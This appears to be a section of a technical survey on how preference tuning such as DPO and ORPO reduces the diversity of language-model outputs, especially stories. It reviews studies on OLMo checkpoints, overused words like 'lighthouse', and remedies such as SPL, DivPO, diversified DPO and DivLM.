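*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five preference methods, including DPO and ORPO, on Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. It tested how well the training carried over to a new domain, for example from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news. Training on synthetic pairs in which a larger model's response was always preferred to the original one usually adapted the models best, but it also caused mode collapse, a severe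 loss of variety. This finding concerns the training data and does not show whether ORPO or DPO preserves more diversity.

### Separating DPO from the other stages

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at every stage of training, so researchers can sample from the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and the final model. The final stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

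In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) did this for stories, using 7-billion-parameter models from two OLMo generations. They chose 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with at least 50 human stories, and generated 50 stories per prompt at every stage. To keep the base models on task, they began each story with the first 20 tokens of a human one.

Both SFT and DPO reduced diversity, and RLVR had little further effect. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to DPO, chiefly because recall fell much more at the DPO stage than at the SFT stage. Recall is the share of human stories that have model stories close by in a shared embedding space. It needs large samples, so the team calculated it over all prompts together. The evidence that DPO is mainly responsible therefore comes mostly from comparisons across prompts.

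Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 7B points to SFT instead. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from two versions of the model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons first. The table shows embedding distances between answers to the same prompt for three open-ended tasks: WritingPrompts (story prompts), Alpaca (general requests) and PRISM (conversations about contested values).

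| Stage | WritingPrompts: Instruct, Think | Alpaca: Instruct, Think | PRISM: Instruct, Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540, 0.540 | 0.319, 0.319 | 0.408, 0.408 |
| SFT | 0.276, 0.240 | 0.170, 0.141 | 0.141, 0.100 |
| DPO | 0.225, 0.205 | 0.120, 0.118 | 0.096, 0.089 |
| RLVR | 0.202, 0.199 | 0.113, 0.146 | 0.090, 0.091 |

For the Instruct model, 72 to 84 per cent of the total fall on these tasks came before DPO. DPO still removed 18 per cent of the remaining distance on stories, 29 per cent on general requests and 32 per cent on contested values.

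DPO's effect also depended on the model it started from. Averaged over all 15 tasks, DPO reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 23 per cent of the base model's level, and the Think model's by only 4 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. The Think model had learned to imitate two teacher models and had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity, so DPO had little left to remove. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO increased diversity slightly.

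Several differences between the two studies could explain why they reached different conclusions about which training stage is responsible. They used different generations of OLMo, trained on different data. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave each sample its own human-written opening, which adds variety at every stage and stops the base model from straying. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, against 1 in the earlier study. Both studies found that DPO made stories less diverse, but neither supports a fixed figure for DPO's share of the lost diversity.

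### Theme, emotion and style

*Narrative Flattening* (May 2026) compares story continuations by OLMo 32B with the original human endings. Its researchers cut human stories off at four points, between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through, and had the model write five continuations from each point at each of the four stages. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a set of writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

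The study measures three aspects of a continuation:

- **Theme.** The distance between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences shows how far the topic jumps. The measure is the standard deviation of these jumps divided by their average. It is high when a story dwells on one thing and then shifts abruptly, and low when it moves in even steps.
- **Emotion.** A classifier labels every sentence, and the study tracks the share that express conflict, surprise or curiosity, and the share that are neutral.
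- **Style.** A network trained to respond to style and ignore content produces an embedding for each sentence. The study measures how much the average style varies from one continuation to another.

These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme: unevenness of jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Emotion: conflict, surprise or curiosity (%) | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
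| Emotion: neutral (%) | 28.7 | 13.2 | 34.9 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Style: variance across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style: variance within one opening (base = 1) | n/a | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Half of the loss of diversity in theme between the base model and the final one came before DPO. The share was 73 per cent for conflict, surprise and curiosity, and 94 per cent for style across stories. It was only 30 per cent for style within one opening, the measure closest to what a reader sees when asking for several versions. RLVR added little to the loss on any measure.

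The base model wrote almost twice as many emotionally charged sentences as humans did. SFT brought the number close to the human level, so it looks like a loss of emotion compared with the base model but not compared with human writing. DPO then reduced the number well below the human level, although fear and sadness became slightly more common at that stage.

The 94 per cent figure for style is misleading. The base model's continuations of these stories averaged 12 sentences, compared with 56 for the human endings, and an average over fewer sentences varies more by chance. When the researchers used eight sentences from each continuation, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50.

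The prompts also differed. The base model received only the story so far, while the later models received an instruction to continue it in the same style. As a control, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. In a separate calculation on the *New Yorker* stories, this alone reduced style variance from 3.02 to 0.70. SFT then lowered it to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34, so each removed 0.18 once the prompt was accounted for.

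SFT and DPO contributed differently again to the loss of diversity in the other two sets of stories. On StoryStar, SFT raised style variance from 1.01 to 1.45 and DPO cut it to 0.31. On the workshop stories, SFT caused the entire fall in thematic unevenness.

By the end of training, the source of a story hardly affected how the model continued it. The human collections differed in style by up to 0.61 on the study's distance measure, but the final model's continuations of them differed by at most 0.01.

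The researchers describe their findings as geometric, meaning that the findings show where the model's writing moved but not which data or rewards moved it. They also did not ask readers whether the later continuations felt flatter, and the networks they used for measurement were trained mostly on web text, which may exaggerate the distance to literary fiction. In checks on Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the finished models wrote fewer charged sentences than their base models on all three sets of stories. These checks did not include intermediate checkpoints, so they are evidence about post-training as a whole, not about DPO specifically.

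### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Finished commercial models also show a loss of variety, though their developers do not publish the intermediate stages. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of the request "Write a story" to four models (OLMo 7B Thinking, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), repeating each version 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven professions such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse".

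"Lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories, compared with 0.09 per cent of 272,600 human stories from Reddit. The Reddit writers were responding to specific prompts, which probably explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain a more than 500-fold difference.

The four models shared some habits but also had their own, although the abstract reports little difference between them. All four overused "lighthouse", but Claude used it nearly seven times as often as GPT-5.4-Mini. The names varied even more. Elias appeared mainly in Gemini's output, at 10,752 uses per million words compared with 9 in Claude's. Mara was just as typical of GPT-5.4-Mini, and Elara of OLMo.

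Hamilton and Mimno then searched for the 11 words in the training data of OLMo 3, which is public. The words were rare in published novels and in the web text used for pretraining. They were more common in stories from the later stages:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0 |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9 |

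The abstract traces the words to preference data, and a larger share of stories contain them there than in the SFT data. But about 70 per cent of the stories containing them are in the SFT data, and even in the DPO data, 92 per cent of stories contain none of them. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data cannot explain how often the models use them.

The count is also limited because, for preference pairs, it covers only the preferred responses. DPO learns from the contrast between the two responses, so if lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, their presence in the preferred ones would do little to make the model favour them. Hamilton and Mimno also did not sample stories from OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints, which would have shown when the pattern appeared. Their search shows that the words were in the preference data, but not that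 DPO made them dominant.

### Variety among good answers

Some of the lost variety was in outputs that were not worth reading. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories with 90 different ideas, but only 20 of the stories are readable, and those contain 18 ideas. After training, the model writes 100 stories with 30 different ideas, and the 80 readable ones contain 25. Raw diversity has fallen by two thirds, but the readable stories contain more ideas than before.

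*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measured diversity on open-ended tasks that a computer can score. Preference-trained models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, often had lower raw diversity than SFT or base models, but they had higher diversity when only outputs above a quality threshold were counted.

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared how much training reduced the embedding distance among all answers with how much it reduced the distance among correct ones. If the distance among correct answers fell almost as much, training made good answers more alike, but if it fell much less, most of the lost variety consisted of errors.

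| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

The two studies are compatible. In the example above, training raises the number of different ideas among the good stories from 18 to 25, but the number of good stories rises from 20 to 80, so ideas are repeated more often. Training therefore helps someone who samples many stories and keeps the best ones, but someone who reads whatever the model writes will notice the repetition.

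IFEval is the closest of the six tasks to open-ended writing, because many different texts can satisfy a requirement such as a word limit. It is also the task where errors made up the smallest share of the lost diversity. The same calculation isn't possible for stories, because they have no test of correctness. GPT-4.1 mini rated the finished Olmo 3 models' stories above the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, so some of the lost variety probably came from poor stories. The effective number of different stories per prompt, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 out of 16.

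## 2025 and 2026: why diversity falls and what restores it

Preference training makes even good stories more alike. Researchers have blamed the training objective, the judges' taste and the recording of ties as wins in preference data, and have proposed different remedies for each.

### How a mild preference becomes a rule

As the derivation of DPO showed, when 60 per cent of people prefer story A to story B and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of A by about 58. If the reference model writes each story half the time, the optimal policy writes A about 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of people prefer B.

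Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the loss of diversity to this amplification. They point out that the KL penalty does two jobs with one setting, because it is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. Raising beta makes the output more varied, but it also ties the policy more closely to the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each quantity its own weight:

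$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Following the same steps as in DPO's derivation leads to a loss on preference pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

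When alpha equals beta, this is DPO. The table shows how often the optimal policy writes story A when beta is 0.1 and the reference model has no preference.

| Alpha | 60% of judges prefer A | 80% of judges prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 98% | over 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |

At an alpha of 1, the policy writes each story as often as people prefer it. Whether that is good depends on why the judges disagree. If 40 per cent of readers really prefer B, a policy that almost never writes B serves them badly. But if they misread the stories or clicked carelessly, amplifying the majority view removes their errors. Judges disagree on 37 per cent of the Anthropic conversations, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be noise. In their experiments, settings between DPO and an alpha of 1 worked best.

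They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on those conversations and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They compared SPL with a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity, and SPL offered the better trade-off in all nine pairings of the two. When the prompt asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the doctor in the DPO model's stories was repeatedly named Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but some stories broke down into fragments of code. SPL with alpha at twice beta also varied the names, with much less damage to the text.

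Slocum and colleagues describe alpha divided by beta as a global temperature, because it flattens the distribution over whole responses rather than over single tokens. They count it as an advantage that the most preferred responses remain the most likely, but that does not guarantee readable output. Suppose a policy writes one of 100 good stories 99 per cent of the time and spreads the other 1 per cent over a million bad ones. A global temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results. Each good story is still about 1,000 times as likely as each bad one, but together the bad ones make up 91 per cent of the output. The trained SPL models stayed mostly readable even at a global temperature of 11, presumably because training stopped far from the optimum. The experiments therefore show that a larger alpha helps in practice, but they are weaker evidence that the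 theory explains why.

Sharpening also cannot explain the diversity lost during SFT, which has no beta. In Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT accounted for most of the fall. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the dataset. This may be why studies disagree about which stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for example, cites a finding by Liu that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, so users would often want every answer to have the same meaning.

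### Judges prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argued in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. Sharpening can amplify such a preference, but it would have nothing to amplify if judges were evenly divided between two stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises their evidence as showing that annotators favoured responses that were more likely under a base model, even when the responses were equally correct.

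A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that the reward for a story is its quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\tau/\beta}\;e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes one story 80 per cent of the time and an equally good one 20 per cent of the time. If $\tau$ is 0.1, a made-up value, the more familiar story has a reward advantage of 0.14, and about 53 per cent of judges prefer it. Hardly anyone would notice a bias that small in a dataset. But with beta at 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the optimal policy writes the familiar story 94 per cent of the time.

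Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because a reward model that predicts judges perfectly also reproduces their bias. The evidence is less direct for fiction than for factual answers. Two error-free stories can still differ in quality, and the more predictable one may be better written.

### When a tie has to have a winner

A judge may also have no real preference between two stories. The optimal policy then keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. But most preference datasets record a winner anyway, so training pushes the policy towards whichever story the judge happened to pick.

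Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested how such pairs affect DPO. They sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie, labelling the higher-scoring one as preferred. They also picked out near-ties among the Reddit summaries. Adding ties to the clear pairs lowered quality at almost every level of KL divergence but kept the policy closer to the reference model. The effect was strongest in translation, where half of the pairs were ties.

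If forced choices were a major cause of lost diversity, adding more of them should have pushed the policy further away. Arbitrary labels on many similar pairs probably mostly cancel out. Developers often discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. This improves quality but loses the information that the two responses in each pair were about equally good.

Chen, Yang and colleagues keep that information by giving a tie its own probability. In one of their two versions, two evenly matched responses tie with probability 0.5, and each wins with probability 0.25. If the margin between their implicit rewards grows to 2, the probability of a tie falls to 0.25, and the loss on a pair labelled as a tie rises from 0.69 to 1.40. Training therefore pulls the margin on tied pairs back towards zero. With this loss, adding ties no longer reduced quality. The experiments covered only translation and summaries,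 so whether the loss makes stories more varied is still unknown.

Keeping the reference model's ratio helps little if it is already lopsided. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a flatter target for responses that all succeed. If the reference model favours one successful option over another by 4 to 1, the target at the paper's standard setting is 2 to 1. On navigation, puzzle and web-shopping tasks, the method achieved a higher success rate and a wider range of successful strategies than DPO with ties. A program can check whether an attempt at these tasks succeeded, but it can't do so for a story.

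### DivPO: choosing rare good responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss alone and change which responses form a pair. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses near the top of the range of scores become candidates for the preferred response, and those near the bottom become candidates for the rejected one. A setting $\rho$ fixes how much of the range counts as near.
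3. The most unusual of the good candidates becomes the preferred response.
4. The most typical of the bad candidates becomes the rejected response.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30 per cent. Ordinary DPO pairs the response scoring 10 with the one scoring 0. DivPO pairs the most unusual response scoring 7 or more with the most typical one scoring 3 or less. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, made up of words rare in the pool, or rated as different by another language model.

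Choosing improbable responses directly counters typicality bias. Rejecting typical ones should also avoid the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of unlikely text mostly raises the probability of the output that was already most likely.

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to generate a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a set format. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if the format was valid and 0 if not. The DPO pairs contrasted valid answers with invalid ones, while the DivPO pairs also contrasted rare valid answers with common ones. The table shows results from 10,000 answers per model. Diversity is the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes.

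| Training | Valid answers (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 24.1 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 99.3 | 20.4 |
| DPO, online | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 98.7 | 45.0 |
| DivPO, online | 99.8 | 54.1 |

(The paper's abstract describes the online result as a 45.6 per cent improvement, but that is the difference in percentage points. DivPO's diversity was more than six times DPO's.)

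The drop from 24.1 to 20.4 per cent under DPO with fixed pairs may not be a real loss, because a model that gives twice as many valid answers will repeat itself more. This doesn't explain the online DPO result, where the model named only about 320 different cities in 10,000 valid answers, while the untrained model named about 630 in fewer than half as many valid answers.

The explanations so far don't account for this collapse, because all valid answers had the same reward, no human judged them, and no pair contrasted one valid answer with another. The optimal policy would have kept names and cities in their original proportions. A more likely cause is feedback. Common names appear most often among the preferred responses, so training makes them more common, and the next batch contains even more of them. Online SFT on the valid answers has the same feedback but kept more diversity, at 17.1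 per cent, so lowering the probability of rejected responses probably contributed to the collapse.

The main result for stories is smaller than it looks because the task was only to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. On this task, Lanchantin and colleagues report a 74.6 per cent gain in diversity over DPO with $\rho$ at 30 per cent, with a 6.4 per cent drop in reward. To get full stories, they gave the words to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each of 16 lists per title.

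| Source of the five words | Different words in the stories | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

With $\rho$ at 30 per cent, the stories had 15 per cent more distinct words than with DPO and 6 per cent more than before training. The measure counts words, so it does not show whether the plots differed. The model that wrote the stories was also not trained with DivPO.

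### Diversified DPO and ORPO: weighting unusual stories

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, March 2025) proposed a method that works with both DPO and ORPO. It keeps all the pairs but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight $\delta$, which is larger when the preferred response is unlike the other responses to the same prompt. In diversified ORPO, the weight applies to the SFT term as well as the odds-ratio term.

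To find the weights, they embed all the responses to a prompt and calculate each one's average distance from the others. They then rescale these averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and multiply them all by the same number so that the weights add up to the number of responses.

Suppose four people answer the same writing prompt. Stories A, B and C are about lighthouse keepers, and D is about a burglar who opens a bakery. The distances are 0.1 between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. D is 0.6 from A, 0.7 from B and 0.8 from C.

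| Story | Average distance | Rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.70 | 1 | 2.67 |

If readers preferred D to B and A to C, the first pair has a weight of 2.67 and the second a weight of 0. The model therefore learns a lot from the burglar story and nothing from story A, even if A was the best of the four.

The distances can reflect meaning or style. A combined version takes the geometric mean of the two rescaled values before the last step, so a story with the lowest value on either measure gets a weight of zero, and up to two of the four stories could drop out as preferred responses.

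Chung and colleagues tested the method on stories from Reddit's writing-prompts forum, using upvotes to decide which story in a pair was preferred. The training set had 421,330 stories for 95,805 prompts. At least half of the prompts had only two stories, which are always equally far from each other, so both get a weight of 1. On those prompts the method is identical to ordinary DPO or ORPO, so the extra variety has to come from the prompts with more stories.

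They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then sampled four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. They measured quality with a reward model trained on the upvotes, and diversity of meaning and style with embedding distances. Weighting by meaning or by style made the stories more varied in that respect, and weighting by both increased both kinds of diversity. Four of the six diversified DPO models matched or exceeded ordinary DPO in quality. Diversified ORPO also gained diversity and lost little quality. The best model, Llama trained with diversified DPO using both weightings, came close to the human stories in diversity and to GPT-4o in quality.

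The experiment is also one of the few to compare the diversity of fiction from ordinary DPO and ORPO. DPO scored higher on quality, but its stories were often less varied than ORPO's. On general prompts, however, Hong and colleagues had found that ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's. In the fiction experiment, ORPO was trained on varied human stories with lambda at 0.25, so it mostly learned to imitate them, which would explain its greater variety.

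The data probably mattered more than the weights. Even the ordinary DPO and ORPO models wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o did when it was shown its earlier stories and told to write something different. Chung and colleagues suggest this is because the DPO and ORPO training data contained several people's answers to each prompt.

The quality scores are less certain. The reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with real upvotes, and it rated stories by GPT-4o and other assistants above the human stories it was trained on. Human evaluators therefore compared the combined version of diversified DPO with two other models on 50 prompts. Some of their judgements were undecided.

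| Question | Diversified DPO against GPT-4o | Diversified DPO against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |
| Which set is more varied? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |

The gain in variety over DPO is probably real. The raters reached a decision on 44 prompts and judged the diversified model more varied on 31 of them. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 100 times. But individual raters hardly agreed on this question (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the difference was not obvious to them. The difference in quality was not statistically significant. The raters were five of the paper's authors, who did not know which model had written which stories. They read 100-word summaries by Claude instead of the stories, so their judgements cover plot but not prose.

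**Few responses per prompt.** When Chung and colleagues limited the training data to four stories per prompt, the quality of diversified DPO fell below that of ordinary DPO. They suspected the zero weights, which affect a larger share of the pairs when there are fewer stories. Raising all weights to at least 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level, and choosing the best available stories as preferred responses raised it above that. Both fixes gave up some of the added diversity, but the results were still more varied than with DPO or DivPO. With six or more stories per prompt, the original method worked without a fix. (DivPO had to choose from a few human stories in this comparison, although its inventors designed it for large pools of a model's own responses.)

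### How deep does the variety go?

A model can increase the embedding distance between its stories by straying from the prompt. One of Chung and colleagues' test prompts described a teleporter that moves the user's soul and carries a risk of demonic possession. In all four of GPT-4o's stories, someone picked up an unwanted spirit while teleporting. The diversified model's four stories included one about a couple arguing about teleporters over breakfast and another about a grandfather on a beach holiday in Hawaii. The breakfast story is an original take on the prompt and the holiday story has little to do with it, but embedding distance counts both as diversity.

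Stories can also vary in wording and subject but little in structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became more uniform when models were trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that preference data implicitly favour certain arcs and openings, and that training amplifies this bias. If so, spreading out embeddings would not fix the problem as long as stories with the same arc can have very different embeddings.

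In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (October 2026), Solati Dehkordi and Lampos retrained diversified DPO as a baseline for DivLM, their own reinforcement learning method. They generated ten stories for each of 100 Reddit prompts, and a language model classified each story by genre, tone and style (mainly description, action or dialogue). One variant of DivLM rewarded embedding distance instead of varied genres, tones, styles and names.

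| Llama 3.1 8B | Complete stories (%) | Genres, of 9 | Tones, of 3 | Styles, of 3 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 72.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Diversified DPO | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.236 |
| DivLM, distance reward | 85.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.230 |
| DivLM | 98.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.226 |

The genre, tone and style columns show the average number of different categories in a set of ten stories. The human stories scored 0.297 for embedding distance.

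The diversified DPO model's stories covered more genres and tones than the Instruct model's, so they varied in more than wording. But hardly any of them had an ending, and 60 per cent contained comments that were not part of the story. Human raters gave them 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.9 for diversity, compared with 4.0 and 3.9 for DivLM's stories.

These results look much worse than those of Chung and colleagues, but the conditions were different. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos limited responses to 700 tokens, while the original study allowed 2,048. The Reddit stories in the original study averaged about 500 words, so many would not fit within the new limit, and a model trained on cut-off stories may never learn to finish one. The new training set also drew on only 3,000 prompts. However, the length limit does not obviously explain why the model was also less coherent than the others and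 followed the prompt less often. The study included no ordinary DPO model trained on the same data, so it can't show whether the diversity weights caused any of these problems.

The results for the two versions of DivLM depended heavily on which measure training rewarded. Their embedding distances were almost the same, but the version trained with the distance reward covered no more tones or styles than the Instruct model. The standard version has an advantage in the table because it was trained on the categories that the table counts. The human ratings are better evidence that readers notice the difference.

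### Alternatives to changing the preference loss

DivLM begins by training the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction. It then adds back 60 per cent of the difference in weights between the original Instruct and base models, which restores most of the ability to follow instructions. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards variety within sets of ten stories, but only for stories that meet a minimum standard of quality. Applying the same reinforcement learning directly to the Instruct model raised the average diversity reward only from 0.38 to 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the full method. Evidently, when a model has already lost most of its variety, little remains for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

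In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) generate text by switching between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, taking the base model's token where the next word is uncertain. They then fine-tune the instruction-tuned model on 12,000 of these responses, with markers around the parts from the base model. They measure variety in plot by using a language model to reduce each story to a graph of characters and events and estimate how many changes would turn one graph into another.

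With Llama 3.1 8B, CreativeInstruct raised this plot distance from 0.37 to 0.55, while an existing method that builds creativity into preference optimisation reached 0.51. Both methods made the stories less relevant to the prompt. Relevance scores fell from 4.0 out of 5 to 3.4 for CreativeInstruct and 3.1 for the preference method, so some of the new plots may again have differed because they strayed from the prompt. On the larger Qwen3 32B, the plot distance rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, and a writing-quality score fell from 7.4 to 6.3 out of 10.

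The easiest options, such as raising the sampling temperature, don't change the model. In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's test, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 1 to 1.2 increased the embedding distance only from 0.125 to 0.138, far below the 0.215 that DivLM reached at a temperature of 0.8.

Verbalized sampling, the remedy that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed for typicality bias, changes the prompt. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user might ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one has to come up with four others when asked for five. The method needs no training and works on commercial models, but the model has to generate a whole list for each usable response.
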